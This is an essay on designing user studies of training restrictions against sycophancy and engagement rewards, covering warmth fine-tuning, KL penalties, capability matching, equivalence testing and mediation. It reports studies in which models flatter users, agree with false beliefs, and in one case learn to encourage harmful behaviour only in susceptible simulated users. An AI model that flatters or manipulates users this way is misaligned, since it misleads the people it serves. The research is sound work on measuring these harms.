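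The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened when the user stated a wrong belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it's probably London. The gap was then 11 percentage points, or 12.1 if the user also expressed an emotion. Sadness had the largest effect of any emotion, widening the gap from 7.43 to 11.9 points when the question contained no wrong belief.

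These errors would have been easy to overlook because the warm models scored about the same as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 6.99 points.

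### What a cold model rules out

Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways at once, so the warm models might have become less accurate because of their warmth, or because any further training on old ChatGPT conversations would have reduced their accuracy. To find out which, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same replies in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and fine-tuned three of the five models on the results.

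The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of conditions. This rules out the possibility that training on these conversations harms accuracy regardless of style. The GPT-4o comparison is less well controlled than the other two because cold training was unstable and the researchers had to use a lower learning rate than for the warm version.

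Comparing the warm model with the cold control can't show how much warmth alone raises the error rate, because coldness may have its own effect. Suppose further training raises the error rate by 4 points, warmth raises it by another 3, and a cold style lowers it by 4 by making the model more direct. The warm model's error rate would then be 7 points higher than the original's and the cold model's would be unchanged, so warmth would appear to cause the whole increase when it caused only 3 points. A third model, fine-tuned on the same conversations with no change of style, would show the 4-point increase from further training.

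Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained such a model in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the collection, enlarged it to 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows how many points scores changed from the starting model on tests that overlap with Ibrahim and colleagues'. MASK tests whether a model stays honest under pressure.

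| Model and training replies | TruthfulQA | MASK | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | −9 | −16 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, warm | −9 | −8 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | −9 | +32 | −5 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B, warm | −6 | +34 | −9 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | −3 | −26 | −14 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1, warm | −2 | −11 | −5 | −9 |

The warm version scored higher than its neutral counterpart in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause of the damage is the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not warmth.

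That is a fair objection to any study without a neutral control, but it doesn't settle what happened in Ibrahim and colleagues' models. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and their training seems to have damaged the models much more. After training on the original replies, Llama lost 14 points on a mathematics test and DeepSeek lost 27, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept their scores on the same test. General damage that large could hide a moderate effect of warmth. The newer study's sycophancy test was also of little use here, because all three models sided with the user more than 90% of the time before fine-tuning.

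Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that tone does matter. They built a smaller training set that more closely resembled the tests, and wrote one version with warm replies throughout and another with a tone suited to each task, such as a firm tone for questions that invite flattery. All three models scored 7 to 29 points lower on MASK when trained on the warm version than on the other, although they did as well or slightly better on TruthfulQA. Warmth probably makes some models less honest in some situations, but the size of the effect is uncertain because neither team compared warm, neutral and cold versions of the same models.

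### From the behaviour back to the objective

None of these experiments changed what training maximises. To use them as evidence about an optimisation restriction, one has to assume that the restriction changes this behaviour, by a known amount, and changes little else that matters to users. In symbols:

effect of the restriction = f(bR) − f(bU) + other effects

Here bR and bU are the amounts of the behaviour in the restricted and unrestricted models, and f is the curve that links the behaviour to the outcome. Kirk and colleagues' trial estimates f, but bR and bU have to come from other sources.

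There is some evidence that rewards change behaviour of this kind. In Meta's live test, the model became more cheerful as the weight on Love reactions rose, but nobody scored it for relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues suggest that current models may be so sociable because they are trained on preferences from single interactions, and friendliness appeals most at first. Their trial supports the claim about friendliness's early appeal but didn't test whether this kind of training makes models more sociable.

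The link between sycophancy and the reward may be weaker than people assume. Yang and colleagues extracted a steering direction for sycophancy from each of their three models and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. They caution that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset caused the behaviour.

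The size of the change matters as much as whether there is one. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at λ = 0.28. An experimenter could put two differently trained arms on the same scale. If the restriction lowered the relationship-seeking score by 0.7 points out of 10, that would equal a change in λ of about 0.3, at 2.39 points per unit of λ.

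The trial's main comparison covers a far wider gap of 1.5, between relationship-seeking arms that average λ = 0.75 and relationship-avoiding arms that average λ = −0.75. If f were a straight line, this restriction would have a fifth of the effect in the trial, reducing separation distress by about 1.2 points rather than 6.

The effect of a restriction also depends on where the model starts, because attachment peaked near λ = 0.5. A restriction that lowered λ from 0.5 to 0.2 should reduce attachment, while one that took a very effusive model from 1 to 0.7 might increase it.

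The assumption that nothing else changes is the hardest to defend. Steering towards relationships also raised sycophancy, and warm fine-tuning may have raised the error rate. A change in the reward would probably have more side effects than either. Meta's reward for Love reactions made the model say goodbye at odd moments and ask fewer questions, and a friendliness vector would not reproduce either effect.

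A trained model can also learn to treat users differently. Williams and colleagues' model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the simulated users who rewarded it. A steering vector acts on every reply to every user, so a steering trial may badly underestimate the effect of an engagement reward on the few susceptible users.

### A study that joins training to steering

One experiment could test the whole chain. The experimenter would train a restricted and an unrestricted model from one checkpoint and measure how relationship-seeking each became. They would then create two more arms by steering, one in which the unrestricted model is only as relationship-seeking as the restricted one, and one in which the restricted model is as relationship-seeking as the unrestricted one. Random assignment of users to all four might give these invented averages for separation distress:

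| Training | Behaviour at the unrestricted level | Behaviour at the restricted level |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 44 | 41 |
| Restricted | 43 | 40 |

The restriction lowers distress by 4 points, from 44 to 40. Changing the behaviour alone lowers it by 3 points, whichever way the model was trained. Changing the training while holding the behaviour constant lowers it by 1 point. Friendliness would then account for about three-quarters of the restriction's effect, and something else for the remaining quarter.

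If steering the unrestricted model down had left distress at 44, the restriction would be working through some other behaviour, and Kirk and colleagues' curve wouldn't describe its effect. The experimenter should therefore score sycophancy, accuracy and helpfulness in all four arms, to look for that behaviour and to check that the steering hadn't changed it too.

The same λ may have different effects on two differently trained models, so each would need its own calibration study with human raters. Matching average friendliness wouldn't be enough if the unrestricted model were friendly mainly to lonely users. The raters would have to see conversations with different kinds of users, and the experimenter would have to compare the arms separately for each kind.

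## Keeping capability equal between the arms

The experimenter can adjust friendliness directly with a steering vector, but has no similar way to adjust capability, meaning what a model can do on tasks with a checkable answer. If the restricted model is worse at arithmetic after training, its users may fare worse for that reason alone. If it has barely learned anything, like the agent in Heath's short run, it may look safe only because it has learned so little. The experimenter can check for both problems before any user sees the models, although benchmarks don't measure how helpful people find them.

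### What the developer can hold equal

| Held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Everything that training changes |
| Prompts and reward data | How much the model learns from them |
| Compute | The number of steps, if one arm's steps cost more |
| Training steps | How far the model moves from the checkpoint |
| KL divergence from the checkpoint | The direction in which it moves |
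| Reply length | What the replies contain |
| Benchmark score | Skills and habits that the benchmark doesn't test |

The developer sets the checkpoint, prompts, data, compute and steps before training. KL divergence, reply length and benchmark score are results of training, so the developer can match them between the arms only by adjusting something else.

That is why the items on the list conflict. Suppose a long-horizon arm simulates three extra turns for every reply, so each of its steps uses four times as much compute as a step in the other arm. If both arms get the same total compute, the long-horizon arm can take only a quarter as many steps.

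Training both arms for the same number of steps doesn't guarantee that they move equally far from the starting model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares training that penalises KL divergence with training that encourages varied replies instead. With a well-tuned penalty, the model moved away from its starting point quickly at first and then slowly. Without one, the updates tended to get larger as training went on, even at a much lower learning rate.

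Equal KL divergence, in turn, doesn't guarantee equal skill. Suppose the starting checkpoint answers a certain question correctly half the time. One trained model gets it right 90% of the time and another only 10%. The KL divergence is the same for both:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

Real training runs show milder versions of this. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained small summarising models for 1,500 steps each and varied how often it reset the reference point for the KL penalty. Less frequent resets gave a better trade-off between KL divergence and "gold" reward, the study's stand-in for true quality.

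Forcing the replies to equal length can also interfere with learning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), Kim, Wang and colleagues trained a small model to choose chess moves under different limits on how much it could write. The model reached similar accuracy in different styles with limits of 2,048 and 1,024 tokens, but it never learned the task properly with a limit of 512.

### Equal penalties, unequal movement

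Developers usually control KL divergence through a penalty in the training objective. Training looks for the model π that maximises

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the reward, π₀ is the starting checkpoint and β sets the strength of the penalty. It seems natural to give both arms the same β, but they will usually move different distances.

If training fully succeeds, the probability of each reply y is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β). A reply's advantage therefore depends on how far its reward exceeds the others', divided by β. (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives its results from the same formula but uses β for the inverse quantity, so there a larger β means a weaker penalty.)

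Suppose the starting checkpoint gives replies A and B from the engagement example half the time each. A beat B by 1.6 to 1.1 when engagement was rewarded in full, but B beat A by only 0.8 to 0.7 when the engagement term was removed.

| Arm | Lead of the winning reply | β | Probability of the winning reply | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.5 | 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.65 |
| Restricted | 0.1 | 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.11 |
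| Restricted, weaker penalty | 0.1 | 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.65 |

With the same penalty, the unrestricted model moves about six times as far. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the general rule that only the ratio of the penalty weight β to the reward scale matters. Multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as dividing β by five. A return summed over several turns often has a wider spread than a single reward, so this problem also affects comparisons of horizons.

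A developer can instead adjust the KL penalty, β, during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) took this approach, with a target of 0.15, because the same β had produced different KL divergences in models of different sizes. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the median β needed to stay on target ranged from 0.09 to 0.20 across settings that varied how many lies the training detector could catch.

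But equalising the movement changes the question. In the last row of the table, the restricted model moves as far as the unrestricted one only because its training optimises much harder for a small difference in helpfulness. Keeping β equal shows what happens if a developer deletes the engagement term and changes nothing else, while keeping KL divergence equal shows what happens if the developer uses the same amount of movement for a different purpose. An experimenter should choose between these questions before training and report both β and the KL divergence for each arm.

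### Matching one quantity, choosing checkpoints or drawing curves

The simplest strategy is to match the arms on one quantity, such as training steps, and report the others. Researchers don't have to make any choices after seeing the results, but the arms may end up with unequal capability.

A second strategy is to save checkpoints throughout training and pick a pair, one from each arm, with equal benchmark scores. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, give a good reason to take capability into account. They fine-tuned four small models on harmless data and tested them after each of five passes through it. Accuracy on the training task mostly kept rising, while harmful replies generally became more common during the first two passes and then less common. A researcher who stopped early would have concluded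 that fine-tuning made the models less safe, but waiting for the best accuracy would have shown little lasting harm in most of them.

They also found cases where a loss of capability looked like a loss of safety. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered safety questions with a single letter. An automated safety judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

Choosing checkpoints by benchmark score creates the same selection problem as choosing versions by retention, because luck affects both benchmark scores and retention. If there are several pairs to choose from, the experimenter could also unintentionally favour the one with the largest difference in sycophancy. Fixing the selection rule in advance and retesting the chosen pair on new questions deals with both problems.

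Equally capable checkpoints may have had very different amounts of training, and matching them on capability doesn't correct for this. If the unrestricted arm learns faster, its matching checkpoint comes from earlier in the run, when the model has had less time to learn to flatter people. Matching could then hide the effect under study.

The most informative strategy is to train each arm at several strengths, give all the models to users and compare whole curves. In this invented example, a higher user outcome is better.

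| Training | Unrestricted: capability | Unrestricted: user outcome | Restricted: capability | Restricted: user outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 70 | 60 | 66 | 61 |
| Medium | 76 | 58 | 72 | 63 |
| Heavy | 82 | 54 | 78 | 64 |

After heavy training, the restricted model's users are 10 points better off, but the model is 4 points less capable. Linear interpolation between the unrestricted results gives an estimated outcome of 56.7 at a capability of 78, so the gap at equal capability is 7.3 points. At a capability of 72, the gap is 3.7 points. The restriction makes a bigger difference at higher capability, which a single matched pair couldn't have shown.

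*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses curves of this kind to compare two training algorithms. The researchers varied the penalty weight and plotted reward against KL divergence, and the two curves were very similar. A reward model did the scoring, so each point was relatively easy to produce. In a user study, every point needs its own group of people, so an experimenter may be able to test at most three strengths per arm.

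The curves may not overlap in capability. If the best restricted model scored 68 and the weakest unrestricted one 70, no models could be compared at equal capability, and extending either line would be a guess. Training the unrestricted arm more lightly would eventually produce an overlap, but the curves are certain to meet only at the starting checkpoint, where the models are identical. The closer the compared models are to that checkpoint, the less a finding of "no difference" means. It would be better to report how much the restriction reduced capability, alongside the difference in user outcomes.

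### The same answers from different reasoning

Even a perfect match on a benchmark shows only that the arms are equal on what the benchmark measures. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, training a 70-billion-parameter model on school maths problems in different ways. One version wrote many solutions to each problem and learned from those that reached the right final answer. Another learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

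The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5% of the time for the model trained on final answers and 22.3% for the model trained on steps. Human annotators then read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model, and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model and 11.4% of those from the step-trained model.

The annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The answer-trained model's solutions contained mistakes that both annotators marked in 7.9% of cases (about 16 solutions), compared with 4.8% (about 10) for the other model. For mistakes that either annotator marked, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%. The answer-trained model did worse on both measures, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

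The two models' final-answer error rates are also slightly less closely matched than they appear. For the answer-trained model, Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds of training and kept the round with the lowest error on the test questions, which favoured that model. They used a separate validation set to decide when to stop training the other model, so it had no such advantage.

Kim and colleagues provide a more recent and better controlled example. They first fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to analyse chess positions in a fixed format. They then trained two arms from each checkpoint, one rewarded for the move and the other also rewarded for correct claims in the analysis. The last column shows how often the model chose the move that its own analysis rated highest.

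| Model | Training reward | Found the best move | Move matched its own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | None (starting checkpoint) | 21.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 | Move only | 53.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 | Move and analysis | 53.6% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | None (starting checkpoint) | 21.5% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | Move only | 54.1% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | Move and analysis | 54.5% | 98.5% |

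The two trained arms are almost equally accurate, but the Llama model trained only on moves contradicted its own analysis more than two-thirds of the time. It did worse on this than the starting checkpoint, which shows that rewarding only the move damaged something the model could already do. This result is more informative than the improvement in the other arm, which is unsurprising because that arm was rewarded for sound analysis.

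In another test, Kim and colleagues compared an analysis-trained checkpoint with one trained only on moves that had nearly equal accuracy. They also included a move-trained checkpoint from the same training step as the analysis-trained one. Reporting both comparisons is sensible because readers can see whether the result depends on how the checkpoints were matched. With Qwen3, AI judges rated the analysis-trained model's reasoning 3.42 out of 5, against 2.58 for the move-trained model matched on accuracy and 2.61 for the one from the same step. But the move-trained models had skipped the initial fine-tuning, so the reward wasn't the only difference.

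Neither study involved users. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule relies on both the explanation and the final figure, so the capability tests for a user study should score the steps as well as the final answer.

### "No significant difference" is not equality

Suppose the unrestricted model gets 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and the restricted model gets 79%. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the restriction left capability unchanged. The 95% confidence interval for the restricted model's score minus the unrestricted model's runs from about −4.5 to +2.5 points, so the restriction could have lowered the score by more than 4 points. With 10,000 questions and the same scores, the interval narrows to about −2.1 to +0.1, which still includes zero but rules out a large loss.

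A non-inferiority test turns this into a rule. The experimenter sets a margin, the largest loss of capability that wouldn't matter for the study. If the margin is 3 points, the restricted model is non-inferior when the whole interval lies above −3. The larger test shows this, but the smaller one doesn't.

A non-inferiority test can show only that the restriction didn't make the model less capable. A restricted model that was much more capable would also pass, so the experimenter needs an equivalence test to rule out capability as the explanation for a difference between the two groups of users. An equivalence test requires the confidence interval for the difference in capability to lie within the margin on both sides.

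A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used an equivalence margin of 10 points to compare models' scores in the two languages. Four models' scores differed significantly, but by no more than 4.8 points, and all four passed.

Experimenters have to set the margin before they see the results. With a margin of 2 points, the 10,000-question test above just fails on a 95% interval and just passes on the 90% interval that many equivalence tests use, so an experimenter who chose between them afterwards could get either answer. Labelling the analysis exploratory is an honest way to handle a late choice of margin. *PRISM* (2026) did this when a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the researchers had seen their main results. Another option, which *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) adopts,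 is to report the smallest margin the data would support and let readers judge it.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something of practical importance rather than a round number. The 2-point margin in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) was preregistered, but it was based on how precisely the test could measure accuracy, not on how much a loss of accuracy would matter in practice.

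For a user study, the margin should depend on how much capability affects the outcome. Suppose the experimenter estimates from a pilot study that each point of accuracy changes the user outcome by 0.3 points, and hopes to detect an effect of 2 points. If capability should account for at most a quarter of that effect, or 0.5 points, the margin is 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.7 points of accuracy.

Both models can answer the same questions, which makes the test more precise. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true difference is zero:

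n = (2.49 × √d ÷ m)²

Here m is the margin and d is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 points in accuracy, but d was 17.66%. Showing that they were equivalent to within 2 points would take 2,730 questions, and the test had 1,000. If the true difference were 1 point, it would take about four times as many questions, because only 1 point of the margin would be left.

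Two models can have the same total score and still differ on many questions. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The overall scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. Two arms trained on different rewards will probably disagree more than a model and its compressed copy, so comparing them may require even longer tests.

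The scoring software also needs checking. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's reply, and one model's score on a maths test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a restriction makes a model phrase its answers differently, a strict extraction rule could greatly lower its score even though users would notice no loss of capability.

### What both arms inherit

Both arms inherit the starting checkpoint's tendencies, including any sycophancy. How much difference a restriction can make therefore depends on when models learn to be sycophantic, and researchers disagree about that.

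Yang and colleagues trace most sycophancy to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They estimate that their three models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training. They acknowledge an important gap in the argument, which is that much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so preferences may have shaped the data indirectly.

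*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains how preference training can make a model more sycophantic. The researchers wrote prompts containing a user's mistaken belief and had public reward models score replies that agreed with it and replies that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

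These findings are compatible because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If sycophancy rises by 10 points on 35% of prompts and falls by 5 points on the other 65%, the average rises by only about 0.3 points.

The starting rate also affects how much agreement can rise. In the paper's mathematics, a given reward multiplies the odds of agreement by some factor. If it triples them, a model that agrees half the time rises to 75%, while one that already agrees 95% of the time rises only to about 98%. Some of Yang and colleagues' small increases may reflect this ceiling. Tülu 3's score for echoing users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during preference training, which roughly doubled the odds. But the same model's tendency to drop a correct answer under pressure fell from 50.9% to 45.1%, although it had plenty of room to rise.

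The dispute is partly about what to measure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions and separated two behaviours. Every model that had only been pretrained showed the first, which was deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". The second, giving up an answer when the user objected, was largely absent from those models but present in every checkpoint after further training.

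They also separated how much a claim shifts a model from how strongly the model favoured its original answer. Suppose the right answer leads the user's answer by 2 units of log-odds and the claim takes away 3, so the model switches. If later training raises the lead to 4, the claim can still take away 3 without changing the answer. Judged only by the number of switches, the model would seem to have stopped deferring to users.

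Yao and colleagues' results on giving in to objections conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that the pretrained models often gave in. Both teams tested the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference probably comes from the method. Yao and colleagues raised a bare objection and read the probabilities of lettered answers, while Yang and colleagues had another model judge free-form answers to increasingly elaborate rebuttals. An experimenter should therefore test the starting checkpoint with the same questions and scoring as the finished arms, instead of relying on a published figure.

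If Yang and colleagues are right, restricting only preference training will produce a small difference between the arms. In their tests, where preference training raised sycophancy, the average rise was about 4 points. The opposing judges that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used in training made even less difference. With a 4-point rise, a user who asked 20 questions that invited flattery would get, on average, less than one extra sycophantic answer from the unrestricted model. Only a very large study could detect any effect of that on people's lives.

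The amplification account suggests that the contrast could be much larger on the right prompts. To find them before training, the experimenter can have the starting checkpoint write several replies to each prompt and score them with both arms' rewards. The best candidates are prompts where the checkpoint sometimes agrees with the user and sometimes corrects them, and where only the unrestricted reward favours agreement. The source of the reward data also matters. On mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, chose the more agreeable reply 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In a dataset built to capture diverse values, the difference was −2.3 points.

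*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also describes a model that would make a useful extra arm. The model's reward includes a penalty for agreeing with false claims, just large enough to keep such agreement at the starting checkpoint's level. Of all the models that meet this condition, it is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained model, so it should keep most of what the ordinary model learned. Comparing users of the two would isolate the sycophancy that training adds, because both models keep whatever they inherited from the checkpoint. So far the model is only a mathematical result, and building it would require a detector that can reliably tell agreement from tact.

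## Separating the restriction's effect from a difference in helpfulness

Two models can get similar benchmark scores and still differ in how useful people find them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini several sets of standing instructions and tested each version on 12,032 general-knowledge questions. The ordinary version, with no added instructions, got 54.3% right, and a version told to put accuracy before agreement got 53.0%. Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to the versions to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, people with the accuracy-first version were 0.64 points less satisfied than those with the ordinary one and trusted it 0.52 points less.

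Naveed and Fain changed the prompt, not the training, but a training restriction could have the same effect. People might then open the restricted model less often, give up on it sooner and follow less of its advice. They would also be less likely to become dependent on it, but that wouldn't show that the restriction had removed a harmful incentive, because people are less likely to depend on any model they find less useful.

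Benchmarks are a poor guide to differences in helpfulness. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that users of the three leading chat platforms were about equally satisfied, even though the platforms' benchmark rankings keep changing.

### The alignment tax

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces this term for lost capability or helpfulness to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jan Leike, another AI researcher, later split the tax into parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: a loss of performance, the extra work of development and the delay before release. Only the loss of performance reaches the user. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for it:

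tax = benchmark score before safety training − benchmark score after it

Estimates of the alignment tax vary in size and even in sign. Leike recalls that some benchmark scores fell while OpenAI was training the first version of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes an early finding of a tax in models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but not in larger ones. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced 5% of a model's training data with alignment-focused data and compared it with a model that had the same amount of compute. The alignment-focused model did better on every capability test, scoring 76.2% against 71.5% on hard science questions and 30.5% against 23.4% on software tasks.

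Other methods did reduce capability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that preference training did so on some tasks but not others. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding alignment-related text to pretraining lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, although the budget allowed too few runs to rule out chance.

These figures all come from benchmarks, and most compare a model with an earlier version of itself, whereas a user study needs the difference between its arms. Suppose users complete 60% of their tasks with the starting checkpoint, 80% with the unrestricted model and 75% with the restricted one. The usual formula shows no tax because the restricted model improved by 15 points over the checkpoint, but its users still have a less helpful model than the other group does.

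The restricted model can also be the more helpful one. In Meta's test, putting more weight on Love reactions lowered the helpfulness score, so removing such a reward might make a model more helpful. People might then use the restricted model more, and any extra dependence from heavier use could hide a benefit of the restriction.

### Two routes from the training to the user

A restriction can reduce a user's dependence directly, by stopping the model from flattering them or drawing out conversations. It can also reduce dependence indirectly, by making the model less helpful, so that the user spends less time with it and becomes less attached. Helpfulness and amount of use are both mediators of this indirect effect.

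Experiments on social media show how hard it can be to separate the routes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content and less uncivil content, so any change in their attitudes could come from the different posts or from spending less time there. The drop in use may not be temporary. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that it lasted for months or years in several companies' own experiments.

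A restriction won't necessarily reduce use. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), algorithms designed to reduce polarisation cut the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X.

The total effect covers both routes. It is the ordinary average treatment effect, E[Y(restricted)] − E[Y(unrestricted)], with each model as helpful as its training happened to make it. The controlled direct effect compares the models with helpfulness fixed at some level h:

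CDE(h) = E[Y(restricted, h)] − E[Y(unrestricted, h)]

Y(restricted, h) is how a user would fare with the restricted model if its helpfulness were h. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) points out that there is a separate controlled direct effect for each level of helpfulness, and these effects can differ.

A developer deciding whether to release the restricted model as it stands needs the total effect. The controlled direct effect is useful to a developer who can bring the model to helpfulness h with or without the restriction, perhaps by using a stronger starting checkpoint due next year. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) similarly treats the effect as relevant to policy if the chosen level of the mediator (here, helpfulness) is desirable for everyone and can be set feasibly and ethically.

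Randomly assigning people to the two models is enough to estimate the total effect. To estimate the controlled direct effect without further assumptions about users, the experimenter has to randomise helpfulness as well.

### Is lost helpfulness part of the treatment?

One view is that a loss of helpfulness caused by the restriction is clearly part of the restriction's effect. People use a particular model, with whatever faults its training gave it, so they never experience the restriction at constant helpfulness. If a less helpful chatbot leads a lonely person to ring a friend instead, that is a real benefit, and subtracting it would understate what the restriction does for people.

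However, almost anything that makes a chatbot worse will make people use it less. A developer could get the same benefit from a daily time limit without changing the reward, and would lose that benefit as soon as the next model was more helpful. The next model is likely to be more helpful because, as Leike notes, less capable models are worth less to customers. A study that credited the restriction with this benefit could lead developers to change their training for no lasting gain.

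The total effect should still come first. The restriction causes the loss of helpfulness, so that loss doesn't confound the total effect. It becomes a confounder only when the experimenter claims that the incentive itself was harming people, and that claim also requires the controlled direct effect.

They should also report how the loss of helpfulness affected users. A 6-point fall in dependence is less attractive if people also solved fewer of their problems. Lower helpfulness can even make the targeted outcome worse, for instance if users who can't get a clear answer keep coming back to ask again.

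### Why adjusting for ratings misleads

The simplest way to control for helpfulness would be to compare users who rated their models equally helpful, but flattery raises ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the study that Platformer described, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real past conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. People with the sycophantic model rated the quality of its replies about 9% higher, but were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

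Users may also rate a response highly for reasons other than the quality of its advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that most people who could choose among response styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

A rating of 6 out of 7 may mean different things in the two arms. In the restricted arm it might reflect help worth 6, while in the unrestricted arm it might reflect help worth 5 plus a point for flattery. Matching users by rating would then compare users who got different amounts of help.

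A second problem would remain even if ratings measured help perfectly. Users rate the model after the treatment has affected them, and traits such as loneliness can influence both the rating and the outcome. In this invented example, the restriction has no effect on anyone's dependence. Each arm has 50 lonely users, who score 60 for dependence with either model, and 50 others, who score 20. Because the unrestricted model flatters its users, 40 of its lonely users rate it highly, compared with only 20 for the restricted model. Among the others, 20 in each arm give a high rating.

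| Average dependence | Unrestricted | Restricted | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| People who gave a high rating | 46.7 | 40 | −6.7 |
| People who gave a low rating | 30 | 40 | +10 |

The restriction seems to reduce dependence among people who liked their model and increase it among people who didn't. Both effects are spurious and appear because lonely people make up two-thirds of the high raters in the unrestricted arm but only half in the restricted arm. An experimenter who had measured loneliness beforehand could adjust for it, but they can't measure every trait that matters.

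Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that this bias can be of any size and in either direction, and that a larger sample doesn't remove it. They reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals and found that 35 conditioned on a post-treatment variable, often by dropping participants because of something that happened after the treatment. A chatbot study that excluded people who sent fewer than ten messages would make the same mistake, because the restriction may affect how many messages people send.

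More elaborate statistical methods can estimate how much of an effect passes through a mediator, but only by assuming that no unmeasured trait affects both the mediator and the outcome. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) shows that, without this assumption, an experiment that randomises only the treatment can't even establish whether the effect through the mediator is positive or negative. This result applies when the mediator and the outcome can each take only two values.

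### Measuring help by results

Flattery has less influence on results that someone else can check. In a second study, Naveed and Fain asked 198 other people to write two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones. Participants got feedback from one version of the model and revised their drafts. A language model then graded the emails from 0 to 5, with no information about which version had given the feedback.

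People with the accuracy-first version finished 0.03 points ahead of people with the ordinary one, after adjustment for the quality of their first drafts (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). The accuracy-first version, which people had liked less in the discussions, was apparently about as useful as the ordinary one for writing emails.

The two studies involved different people and different tasks, so they don't show that anyone underrated help they had received. The emails were also fairly easy. Drafts improved by only about 0.3 points on average, and since nobody revised without the model, some of that improvement may not have come from its feedback. If the feedback had little effect, the versions could not have differed much in how much they helped.

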